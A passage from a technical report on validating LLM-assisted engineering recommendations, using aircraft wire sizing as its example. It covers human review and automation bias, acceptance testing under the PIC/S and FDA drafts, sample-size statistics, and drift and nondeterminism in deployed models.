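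Graydon and Lehman conclude that none of this demonstrates efficacy, because the examples were small and the models may have seen them in training. Their more lasting objection is that supervising an LLM is a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knows how well people do it. They also doubt that LLMs save much effort, since most of the effort goes into thinking and an LLM mainly saves typing. They suggest giving engineers a checklist of common defeaters instead, which a company could compare with an LLM quite cheaply.

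Current models would surely score higher than the older ones in that survey, but that wouldn't settle the question about supervision, which later work has mostly left open. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) compares LLM-generated hazard analyses and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers, so it again tests the LLM rather than the person reviewing its output.

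*Culture Clashes*, an SAE paper by Thomas and Wagner (2026), classifies uses of LLMs in engineering safety-critical systems. Its criteria are autonomy and impact, which Otten and colleagues also use, and how observable the LLM's product is. Observability is a useful addition because a wrong wire gauge in a table is much easier to see than a missing hazard in a long analysis. Thomas and Wagner also warn about unwarranted rejection. An engineer who distrusts every output may discard a correct warning about a breaker along with the mistakes.

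Volvo Cars hosted one of the few studies with practising engineers, *Leveraging AI for Automated Requirement to Test Alignment in Automotive Embedded Systems* (Sjölander and Svantesson, 2026). Sjölander and Svantesson built an LLM tool that looks for tests that are formally linked to a requirement but don't exercise it. They planted faults to measure how many the tool would find, and asked a small group of practitioners about their workload. The practitioners reported less effort with the tool, but a workload questionnaire can't show whether checking became easier or people checked less.

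### Detection rates in software and medicine

The closest measurements of how engineers review LLM output come from software developers. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers did 72 reviews of programs with planted defects. Developers who started from a ChatGPT review found more of the minor defects but not significantly more of the serious ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which summarises research on automated code review, adds that such reviews redirected developers' attention but didn't save time or raise confidence.

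The best experiments on errors in the advice itself come from medicine, and the table shows four of them. Only the first and last used an LLM. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first, a trial, and *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes the last, a test of a note-writing tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts the results in the second row, from radiologists who saw simulated suggestions. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) received advice from an image-analysis system.

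| Source | Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians, six written cases; for half the physicians, the advice was wrong in three cases | Right first diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the group with unaltered advice |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists, 50 mammograms, suggestion wrong for 12 | With wrong suggestions, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%, against about 80% otherwise |
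| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Pathology experts, 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells, own estimate first | Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 cases, about 7% |
| *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* | 6 emergency physicians, LLM drafts of discharge notes, one invented procedure | 5 of 6 removed it; the least experienced did not |

The physicians in the first row had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could ignore the LLM. Their average understates the effect of wrong advice, because half of their cases had good advice. If they did as well on those cases as the other group, they got the first diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice.

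The pathologists' 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including many for which the AI was right, so it understates how often they accepted wrong advice. They changed their judgement to agree with the AI 67 times, and in 38 of those cases their judgement got worse.

How far this carries over to engineers is uncertain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own job. An engineer who signs a wiring change has a stake in it, and usually has more time than a doctor in an experiment. But the radiologists were experts reading mammograms, and they did very badly. A company would be rash to assume that its engineers catch more than half of the LLM's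 errors before it has measured this.

### When errors pass both layers

The reviewers' detection rate strongly affects how many errors escape. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 recommendations, or 50, are wrong, and that automated checkers catch 80% of those, leaving 10. If reviewers catch 70% of the 10, three errors escape, or 0.3% of all recommendations. If they catch only 40%, six escape, or 0.6%.

To get back to 0.3% with the weaker reviewers, the company would need checkers that catch 90% of the errors instead of 80%.

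The checkers and the reviewers are not independent, for several reasons, so their combined performance can't be calculated by measuring each separately and multiplying the results.

Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors once checkers have removed the easy ones. Suppose 30 of 50 errors are plain, such as a clause that doesn't exist, and 20 are subtle, such as a missing affected item. Reviewers who see all 50 catch 90% of the plain errors and 40% of the subtle ones, for a total of 35 (70%). The checkers catch all 30 plain errors and 10 of the subtle ones, for a total of 40 (80%). If the reviewers then see only the ten remaining errors, all subtle, they still catch 40% of them, which is four. Six errors escape, but the company expected three because it applied the reviewers' overall 70% rate to those ten.

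Automated checks can also affect how carefully people review. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a developer worried that reviewers might stop looking because "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". Similarly, seeing that a design passed its voltage-drop check can discourage an engineer from asking whether the wire length was right. Replacing the engineer with a second LLM may not solve this problem. *Trusting the Tool* investigates whether LLMs that audit code rely too heavily on the assurances of conventional analysis tools.

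Finally, the checker and the engineer may rely on the same source. If the checker uses revision C's limit and the review screen links to revision C, both will accept 9 A.

Review layers overlap less when they check for different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 proposed code changes. The LLM found 10% of the issues that people had raised, but about 40% of its additional comments identified real problems. For the fan, this suggests letting the solver handle the arithmetic and having the engineer focus on intent, assumptions and missing items.

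Good checkers also make a reviewer's job duller and her attention harder to sustain, because they leave few errors for her to find. In the example, they pass 960 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, or one in 96. A reviewer who checks five a day sees about one error a month. Review can be very effective when errors are common. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but few people would do as well if they saw only one error a month.

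### Review procedures and what they cost

The estimates below are based on an ordinary review taking 20 minutes, so 100 recommendations take about 33 hours. These figures are invented, and a company should replace them with its own.

| Procedure | Extra time per 100 recommendations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer forms a view before seeing the recommendation, in 10 minutes | 17 hours | She may still give way to the LLM |
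| The screen shows the evidence before the conclusion | Almost none after the software change | The LLM may have chosen the evidence |
| A second engineer reviews independently | 33 hours | Both may make the same mistake |
| The company seeds five known errors among the real items | About 4 hours, including preparation | It measures detection and finds few real errors |
| Each review has a limit of 15 minutes | Saves up to 8 hours | Engineers may skip the slowest checks |

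Having engineers form their own view before they see the LLM's recommendation has the best support. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the "cognitive forcing" methods that reduce over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, which the pathologists in the table showed even though they had all made their own estimates before they saw the advice. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who had already answered a question still moved towards an LLM's guess, whether it was right or wrong. That experiment used GPT-3.5, but a more fluent model is unlikely to be less persuasive.

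For the fan, the engineer could spend ten minutes in advance listing what a good answer must cover, such as the wire's current limit, the voltage drop, the breaker, the contacts, the load analysis and the manual. She doesn't have to design the whole change. If the recommendation then leaves out the breaker, she can find the omission by checking it against her list. This is one of the few procedures that help with omissions. A company that relies on full verification to avoid qualifying the LLM needs the longer version, in which the engineer also works out the answer herself from revision D.

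Showing the evidence first takes little extra work. The screen gives the fan's data, the clause in force and the solver's results, and reveals "18 AWG" only after the engineer has read them. The passages should come from the document register, because passages selected by the LLM can lead her to the same wrong answer. More explanation isn't always better. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it, provided that checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. An engineer can check an answer that easily against a table of limits with the relevant row marked, but not against three paragraphs of reasoning. In *Confirmation bias*, giving people arguments for both possible answers did not make them more accurate either.

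A warning on the individual item may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the LLM's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three LLMs from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which cue helped. A traffic light based on LLM ratings will also be green for wrong advice if all three models share the error.

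A second reviewer is expensive, and her value depends on not knowing the first reviewer's verdict. If each reviewer independently catches 40% of the remaining errors, together they catch 64%, and the six escaped errors in the calculation fall to between three and four. If the second reviewer only countersigns, the number may stay at six. Independent second review makes sense for changes where an error could injure someone and later tests would be unlikely to reveal it.

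Seeding is the only one of the five that measures how good a company's reviewers are. Someone plants wrong recommendations among the real ones and counts how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 14 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 70%, though a sample of 20 leaves a wide margin of error. The planted errors should resemble the LLM's real mistakes, and the trace records of rejected recommendations are a good source of these. Each kind of error should be counted separately, because a reviewer may catch every wrong unit but overlook every missing item. The planted recommendations also have to be ones that the checkers would pass, or the estimate will be too high.

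A reviewer may accept a planted error, such as the 20 AWG recommendation, so the software must block its release to drawings whatever the reviewer decides. The company should tell engineers that it plants errors and won't use the results to punish anyone. Otherwise engineers will spend their effort on spotting them.

Time limits are mainly a way to control costs. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change the rate of wrongly overturned judgements, which stayed at about 7%, but the resulting estimates seemed to be further from the truth. A limit is safer if the engineer can return an item as "not verified" when time runs out, instead of having to accept or reject it. Managers should also calculate the workload. Forty recommendations a day at 20 minutes each take more than 13 hours, so a single reviewer can't be checking them properly. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether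 the human role a company describes is realistic, and this calculation is an easy way to find out.

For most design changes, the short list written in advance and a steady trickle of seeded errors seem the best value.

### Signs that review is failing

The best-known warning sign is that a reviewer accepts nearly everything, but its meaning depends on how many errors reach the reviewer. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed UK family doctors who use AI to write their notes, and 44% reported errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. A doctor whose tool makes errors that often, and who accepts 99 notes in 100 unchanged, is almost certainly missing some.

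When good checkers leave few errors to find, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of how well engineers review. If one recommendation in 96 is wrong, a perfect reviewer accepts 99% of them. At that error rate, reviewers who catch 70% of the errors have about a 23% chance of accepting 200 recommendations in a row, and those who catch 40% have about a 43% chance, so even such a run does not clearly distinguish the two groups.

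Falling review times may mean that engineers are checking less carefully, or that they have become faster with practice. Comparing review times with the minimum time the checks require is more useful. If opening the drawing and the specification takes four minutes, a reviewer who approves after 40 seconds cannot have opened both. Software logs can show whether the reviewer opened any document that the LLM had not supplied.

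Reviewers who have stopped thinking also tend to copy the LLM's sentences into the decision field as their reasons, or write "OK" for months. Another bad sign is when every rejection concerns something a checker had already flagged and nobody has added a missing item for a long time.

Too many false alarms can cause the opposite failure, in which engineers ignore the tool. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, developers closed 26.2% of the tool's comments without acting on them, and some complained about suggestions outside the scope of their task. An engineer who has dismissed ten pointless warnings about wire labels may dismiss an important one about the breaker without reading it.

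When several of these signs appear together, the company should seed more errors for a few weeks. If reviewers catch fewer than before, it should give each of them fewer recommendations and re-review a sample of the ones they recently accepted, starting with changes that have not yet reached an aircraft.

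## Acceptance testing before release

Before anyone relies on the system, a company has to test the complete system to measure how often the search, the LLM, the checkers and the reviewers together let a wrong wire through. Planted errors measure only how well the reviewers work.

Drug manufacturers already test people and equipment together. In an aseptic process simulation, operators do a normal production run with a growth medium in place of the drug. Drapeau recalls one that failed because of an operator's technique, although the equipment was sound. He proposes testing AI the same way, with a specific person using a specific version of a system for a specific task. A pass would cover only that combination.

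Sections 3 to 7 of PIC/S's *Annex 22* set out a procedure that a design office can adapt. (PIC/S is an association of medicines inspectorates that helped to write the European draft.) The draft excludes LLMs from critical uses, so a drug company can't use these clauses to justify one there. But little in them depends on the type of model. With one step added for measuring the existing process, the procedure is:

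1. Define the intended use and its subgroups.
2. Measure the existing process.
3. Set acceptance criteria by severity of error.
4. Build an independent test set.
5. Approve the test plan.
6. Run the test.
7. Investigate every failure.

### The use and the process it replaces

The PIC/S draft requires a description of the task and of all common and rare inputs, including faulty ones. An expert in the process must approve this description before testing starts. For the wiring example, the task might be "recommend a wire gauge and breaker for one replacement load of up to 10 A on the 28 V supply". The input subgroups could include single wires, bundled wires and circuits with a return wire.

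A system can have a low overall error rate and still perform badly on one type of request. If 10 of 300 test requests involve a return wire and the system gets all ten wrong, its overall error rate may be only 3.3%.

The draft also requires the system to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured how well that process performs. A company can measure this by having engineers re-examine a random sample of closed changes. Counting only faults reported in service would underestimate its errors, because some wrong wires haven't failed yet.

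In the invented figures used earlier, 1% of changes went through with an error. Re-examining 300 changes would find about three errors, which is consistent with a true rate between roughly 0.2% and 2.9%. The company can get a fairer comparison by giving some of the test cases to engineers who work without the LLM.

### Criteria for different errors

With a single pass mark, an error that burns a wire would count the same as one that produces a wrong label. The criteria below are invented examples. The first three apply to errors that remain after the final review.

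| Outcome | Example | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Critical error: could injure someone | 20 AWG accepted for the fan | Below 1%, at 95% confidence |
| Major error: later work would expose it, at a cost | Connector contacts missing from the impact list | Below 5%, at 95% confidence |
| False reason for a sound design | 18 AWG justified by a test that nobody ran | Below 5%, at 95% confidence |
| Unnecessary abstention | No answer to a complete request | At most 15% of answerable requests |

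Without the last criterion, a system that always abstained would pass. At 200 changes a year, the 1% limit allows up to two critical errors a year, which is acceptable only if later tests would catch them before flight.

The company should also measure the LLM's error rate before any checks. If one draft in six is wrong, the system depends heavily on the reviewers, and their workload will be high.

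### Building cases from closed changes

A closed change request supplies a real question and an answer that a board accepted. Unfortunately, that answer has usually spread through the company's files. The new drawing shows the wire, the change notice explains it, and somebody may have added "18 AWG as agreed" to the request itself. If the system can retrieve any of these, the test measures only how well it finds old answers. To prevent this, the test team can:

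1. Take the first saved version of the request, with its original attachments.
2. Remove the change's own documents from a test copy of the index, along with later documents that cite them.
3. Search the rest for the change number, the new part numbers and distinctive phrases from the solution.
4. Check that the prompts contain no examples from the same change.
5. Have engineers work out the answer again from the documents that remain.

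The last step is necessary because the old answer may no longer be correct. For example, 20 AWG could have been right for an 8 A fan on a 3 m run under revision C, but revision D requires 18 AWG if the wire is in a bundle. The company could instead restore the whole index to the date of the request, but it would then be testing an index that nobody will use.

Related requests have to stay in the same set. If a company made the same fan change on five aircraft, all five requests belong in either the development set or the test set. If they are split, the developers will have tuned the prompts on near copies of test requests.

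To keep testing independent, the PIC/S draft requires that the people who develop the system have had no access to the test data. The company must also log access to the data, keep no copies elsewhere and record how many times it has used each item. A small design office may be unable to separate its staff this way, because the engineer who writes the prompts often remembers the old changes. In that case, the draft allows her to work on development only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen the test data.

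The safest test cases are engineering changes that closed after the exact model version was released, because their answers can't have been in the model's training text.

If the team takes only approved changes from the archive, the work will also look easier than it is. Rejected and withdrawn requests are often unclear, and the system will receive those too.

### Adding the difficult cases

Even a large archive may contain few examples of the situations most likely to cause a wrong recommendation. The test team can create more by altering real cases.

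| Situation | How to make it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Superseded revision | Leave revision C in the index with its status blank | Use revision D |
| Conflicting request | Combine the fan's name with the radio's part number | Ask which item the engineer means |
| Missing document | Remove revision D | Abstain and name the missing document |
| Missing information | Leave out the current that the fan draws | Ask for the current |

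A company shouldn't rely on a confidence score to decide when the system abstains. The PIC/S draft suggests that a model flag an outcome as "undecided" when its confidence is very low. Drapeau objects that an LLM's word probabilities don't measure whether a statement is true, so a false statement can have high probabilities throughout. The company can test abstention directly with cases where there is a known reason to abstain.

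Rare cases added to a test set need separate scores. Suppose the system fails 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of those involving an old revision. If old revisions affect 10% of real requests, the error rate in use is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. A test set with equal numbers of each type would give an error rate of 10.5%. The PIC/S draft calls for test data that represent the intended use and also cover its rare variations. A team can do both only if it weights the results or reports them separately.

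### Settling disputed answers

Two engineers should answer each test case separately, using controlled documents and without seeing the LLM's output. If they disagree, each writes down the clause and calculation they relied on, and a third engineer uses these to decide. A majority vote is a poor substitute because two people can share an outdated rule of thumb.

Some test cases have two correct answers. If either of two breakers may protect a fan's wire, for example, the answer key should list both. In other cases the specification is ambiguous, and the correct response is to abstain. The team should decide the correct response to each case before testing the system on it.

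Disputes will also arise when the system's answer differs from the answer key and somebody thinks the system is right. The adjudicator should see both answers without knowing which came from the LLM. She should also re-examine a sample of cases in which the system agreed with the key, because if the team reopens only the system's apparent failures, every correction will raise its score.

Errors in the answer key limit what the test can show. If 1% of the key's answers are wrong, about three of 299 verdicts are unreliable, which is enough to change whether the system passes.

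### The plan, the run and the failures

Under the PIC/S draft, the approved test plan contains the intended use, the metrics and criteria, a reference to the test data, every test step and the calculation method. A plan for an LLM also needs the exact configuration, the number of runs per case and a rule for unusable outputs. It should name the reviewers and specify that they work under their normal time limits and workload. At 20 minutes each, 299 reviews take about 100 hours.

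The team runs each case through the complete system and saves the result after each stage. It can then see, for instance, that the search returned revision C and the checker rejected the wire, so the reviewer did not have to catch it. The team also seeds errors to measure how well the reviewers catch them, and scores those results separately.

The draft requires the company to investigate any missed criterion, any departure from the plan and any test data it left out. A design office should go further and investigate every wrong recommendation, including those that a later stage caught. A near miss may be the only sign that the index lacks a document. The team also has to keep the severity ratings it assigned in advance, because teams tend to downgrade "critical" errors to "major" once those errors threaten a release date.

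After a repair, the failed cases are useful for development but no longer provide independent evidence, so the repaired system needs new cases. Repeated attempts weaken the evidence that a pass provides, even when each attempt uses a fresh test set. A system with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a 299-case test that allows no failures, but about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five such tests. The company should therefore report all attempts, including the failed ones.

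### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the system's true error rate is p. If the cases are independent, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p or more at 95% confidence, the company needs enough cases to make that chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 299 cases. For 0.1%, it gives 2,995.

These numbers apply only if there are no failures. With one failure in n cases, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

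(1 − p)ⁿ + n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

If the system fails one of 299 test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1.6%, so it does not meet the 1% criterion. A longer test can allow one or two failures under the same criterion.

| Failures allowed | Cases to show a rate below 1% | Cases to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a system wrong 0.1% of the time passes the 1% test |
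|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 97% |

As the last column shows, the shortest test rejects about a quarter of systems whose error rate is one-tenth of the limit. The company has to choose the row before testing starts. If it starts with 299 cases and extends the test to 473 only after a failure, a system with a true error rate of 1% has about a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

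To show with 95% confidence that a subgroup's error rate is below 1%, testers need 299 cases from that subgroup with no errors, or 1,495 cases for five subgroups. Twenty error-free cases on circuits with a return wire show only that the error rate for such circuits is below about 14%, at the same confidence level.

All these figures assume that the cases are independent and represent real use. If a team draws its 299 cases from 60 changes, about five from each, and related cases always pass or fail together, it effectively has only 60 independent cases, and the upper bound is 4.9%. The formula also can't correct for the bias introduced when a team picks changes with tidy paperwork. Choosing changes at random from a full list is better, though engineers may still ask vaguer questions once they get used to the system.

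### Repeated runs of the same case

Running each case more than once is useful because an LLM's answers vary, but the repeats don't add new cases. If 30 cases are run ten times each and the system misreads a table that none of them uses, all 300 outputs can be correct. With no failures, the upper bound on the error rate for new requests is 9.5%, the same as for a single run of the 30 cases.

Suppose a team runs 300 cases five times each. The system gets 288 right every time and four wrong every time. The other eight vary, with 12 wrong answers among their 40 runs. The team should report three figures:

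- The average error rate in a single run is 32 of 1,500, or 2.1%.
- The system failed at least once in 12 of 300 cases, or 4%.
- It failed every time in four of 300 cases, or 1.3%.

The first figure best matches normal use, in which an engineer asks once. Its confidence interval must be based on the 300 cases, because treating all 1,500 runs as independent would make it far too narrow. The plan can specify that only the first run counts towards the acceptance criteria, which stops anyone from choosing the best run. A critical error in any run still needs investigation.

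Five runs can easily miss an unstable case. If the system gets a request wrong 10% of the time, it has a 59% chance of getting it right in all five. The repeats also cover only the automated stages, because a reviewer who sees the same fan five times will remember it.

### The FDA's credibility framework

The US approach adjusts the amount of evidence to the risk of each use. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) is a non-binding draft that the agency does not appear to have finalised. It covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, including decisions in manufacturing. It does not cover drug discovery, or office work such as drafting a submission if that work doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Unlike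 the European draft, it doesn't exclude any type of model.

The framework has seven steps: define the question, define the model's role in answering it, assess the risk, plan the evidence, carry out the plan, document the results, and decide whether the model is adequate. Risk combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision.

In one FDA example, an AI system checks images of every vial of an injectable drug for the correct fill volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence of an error is high. But the manufacturer also independently measures a sample from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium. For the fan, the consequence of an error is always high, and the LLM's influence depends on whether the engineer sizes the wire herself.

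The two drafts complement each other fairly well. The PIC/S draft has stricter controls on who may see the test data and ties the acceptance criteria to the existing process. The FDA draft requires confidence intervals for all performance estimates, and it requires an evaluation of the person and the AI together when a person takes part in the decision. It also suggests repeatability studies. Neither draft specifies how many test cases to use.

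According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, the FDA's medical device centre accepts in an August 2026 discussion paper that exhaustive testing of generative AI may be impractical. The centre suggests testing a system's competencies, much as hospitals assess clinicians, and then confirming the results in realistic conditions. It is also considering whether to allow more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. These are still only ideas, open for comment until 19 October 2026.

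### When there aren't enough cases

A design office with 200 suitable changes a year would need about 18 months to collect 299 new cases and 15 years to collect 2,995. It can collect them by running the system on live changes without showing the output to the engineers making those changes. These cases represent real use, and their answers can't leak because nobody has worked them out yet. Reviewers who take no part in the changes would have to judge the outputs. The vendor may well replace the model before the office has 299 cases, and the next section covers retesting after a replacement.

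If a model's credibility falls short, the FDA draft gives a company several options. It can base the decision partly on other evidence, test more rigorously or improve the development data, add controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or reject the use. In practice, a design office can narrow the use, strengthen the deterministic checks or keep verifying every output.

Narrowing the system's use reduces the number of test cases only if it leaves fewer subgroups to test or makes errors less serious. Showing an error rate below 1% for bundled wires alone still takes 299 error-free cases of bundled wires. If the system only suggests which drawings an engineer should open first, a 5% limit may be enough, and 59 error-free cases would show it.

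Better deterministic checks reduce the number of claims that need statistical evidence. Testing the rules for wire current and breaker rating takes dozens of designs at most. If the checker blocks every wrong wire gauge and breaker, the large sample only has to cover the remaining errors, such as a wrong wire length or a missing manual page. This helps most when the rules cover the dangerous errors and the rest are mild. If a missing item could injure someone, the company still needs the large sample to test for omissions.

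With full output verification, the company has to show that its reviewers can catch the LLM's errors, but it doesn't have to prove that the LLM's error rate is low. Under the PIC/S draft, a company that tests a model less because a person makes the decision has to monitor that person's training and performance. Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers under realistic time pressure can detect a fabricated reference, an unsupported claim about a cause or an altered fact.

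Drug manufacturers in the US may have to keep human review of AI output however well the system scores in testing. The FDA's April 2026 warning letter required an authorised person in the quality unit to review and clear any output from an AI agent. As National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) points out, the agency hasn't explained how much review is enough, or whether good test results could justify less.

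## Detecting drift and controlling changes to the AI system

An acceptance test shows only how the system performed when the company tested it. Suppose the wire-sizing system passes in March. In May the provider replaces the model, in June the company issues revision E of the wiring specification, and over the summer engineers start asking about loads on the aircraft's 115 V supply. By September the system may be giving much worse advice than it did in March, but the company can't tell that from the March results.

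### What belongs in the validated configuration

The validated configuration should list every part that can alter a recommendation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the sources of variation in LLM systems into layers, from the random choice of the next word to changes in live databases. Controlling one layer does not prevent variation in the others. For a design office, the list has nine parts.

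| Part | How it can change | How to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights or hosted version | The provider replaces or retires the model | Compare the version named in each response with the approved one |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Someone rewords an instruction | Compare a fingerprint of the text |
| Sampling settings | An upgrade brings new defaults | Log the settings with every request |
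| Serving software (the programs that run the model) | New release, new hardware or compressed weights | Record the version, or rerun fixed requests if the provider hides it |
| Document index | Someone adds, removes or re-splits documents | Compare the index with the document register every day |
| Embedding model (turns text into searchable numbers) | The supplier issues a new version | Store its version with each passage |
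| Tools | A database starts returning values in another unit | Run queries with known answers |
| Checkers | Someone edits a rule or upgrades the solver | Rerun the rules' test designs |
| Stored user feedback | The system saves a correction and adds it to later prompts | Export it and compare, or switch it off |

The embedding model is easy to overlook. Numbers from different embedding models aren't comparable, so a company that switches models must convert every document in the index again. If it uses the new model only for new documents, the latest revision of a specification may become the hardest one to find.

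Records of checkers need the same precision. For the train control data described earlier, Lecomte and Germain record the exact versions of the rule engine and the constraint solver, and the default of two decimal places. That default could affect whether a wire passes, because a checker that rounded to two decimals would treat a voltage drop of 1.004 V as 1.00 V and pass it against the 1.0 V limit.

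Stored feedback can change a system every day without anyone deciding to change it. If an engineer writes "20 AWG was fine here" about a 3 m run and the system adds her comment to later prompts, it may recommend 20 AWG for a 4 m run.

### Four kinds of drift

Changing any of the nine parts changes the system. Three other kinds of drift can make recommendations unreliable even when the configuration stays the same.

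The requests engineers submit can change. The hypothetical acceptance test covered loads of up to 10 A on the 28 V supply, so it provides no evidence about a 115 V load. If the request form has a voltage field, software can count and block such cases. It is harder to notice when engineers who have come to trust the tool write shorter requests and stop mentioning whether the wire is in a bundle.

The governing documents can change. If revision E lowers the limit for bundled 18 AWG wire from 10 A to 7.5 A, a frozen system would still recommend 18 AWG for the 8 A fan, which would be wrong on every aircraft to which revision E applies.

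Reviewers may also catch fewer errors over time, because they check less after months of good answers or because the one who knew the most about connectors leaves. Seeded errors are the best way to measure this decline.

If reviewers used to accept 90% of recommendations and now accept 97%, the model may have improved, the requests may have become easier, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The acceptance rate alone can't distinguish these causes, so the company can start by rerunning a fixed set of cases through the automated stages. If the output matches earlier results, the system probably hasn't changed, and the company can then check whether the mix of requests or the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch has changed.

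EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask organisations how they detect data drift, declining performance and misuse after deployment. A company that monitors just the model version can answer only a small part of that question.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

An LLM's temperature setting controls how random its choice of words is. Identical requests to a shared server often get different answers even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the highest-scoring fragment of text.

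The scores come from very long sums, and computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that graphics processors repeat the same calculation on the same data exactly, so an unpredictable order of additions, which programmers commonly blamed, is not the main cause of varying results.

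The main cause is variation in batch size, the number of requests that arrive at about the same time and are processed together. Batch size affects how the software divides up the sums, which slightly changes the rounding. If two text fragments have almost equal scores, the rounding determines which one the program picks, and all the text that follows depends on that choice. An engineer's answer can therefore change with the number of other customers using the server.

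A lab sent one request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, according to Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels*. When the lab switched to calculation routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

Such routines slow the server down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source serving program. In 50 trials with a small model, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The average slowdown was about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% fall in throughput when one request for reproducible output forced a whole batch through the slower routines. *CoRun* (2026) reduces the slowdown by controlling the shape of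 each calculation instead. It reports throughput 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant routines, with equally repeatable output.

Caching is another source of variation. Servers save the intermediate results for text they have already processed and reuse them when a later request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with 80 multi-step tasks, sending one request at a time so that batching could not interfere. Without reuse, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten set-ups. With reuse, one small model took a different path from its uncached run in 37.4% of tasks. When the researchers compressed its weights to four bits, a common way to fit a model on cheaper hardware, the figure was 82.5%. A separate test on school mathematics found no detectable net change in accuracy, although some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.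 The state of the cache isn't part of the request, so a record of the request doesn't include it.

A company that runs its own copy of a model with fixed weights knows nobody has retrained it. To get repeatable answers, the company must also control the serving software, the batching and the cache. Reproducible serving makes tests much easier to interpret, because any difference between two runs then comes from a change somebody made. It doesn't make the answers right or guarantee the same recommendation when an engineer words a request slightly differently.

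An LLM with reproducible serving might meet the requirement for deterministic output in the PIC/S draft of Annex 22, though the draft excludes LLMs by name.

To reproduce an old output after the model has changed, an investigator needs the old weights, the serving software and the complete saved input. A company can archive all of these for an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. If the model is hosted and the provider has retired it, the company can't rerun it, and the original output in the trace record is the only evidence of what the engineer saw.

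### What happens when a hosted model changes

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that ChatGPT's behaviour on the same tasks had changed within months. The models they tested are long out of date, but newer ones show the same problem.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. Each model graded passages from 0 to 3 for their relevance to a search query, and the researchers compared its grades with human ones. With one prompt, UMBRELA, the model gives the grade directly, while with the other, EXAM, it rates how well the passage answers a set of prepared questions. The ranges in the table cover two collections of queries. "Newly wrong" means the older model matched the human grade and the newer one did not.

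| Change of model | Prompt | Exact matches before | Exact matches after | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | UMBRELA | 56–60% | 36–39% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | EXAM | 39–50% | 45–51% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | UMBRELA | 47–59% | 54–62% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | UMBRELA | 45–52% | 47–51% | 2.3% |

The same change of GPT model made one prompt perform much worse and the other slightly better, so a company can't predict the effect on its own prompts from the provider's benchmark scores. The Flash Lite update improved the average but turned 5.7% of the judgements from right to wrong.

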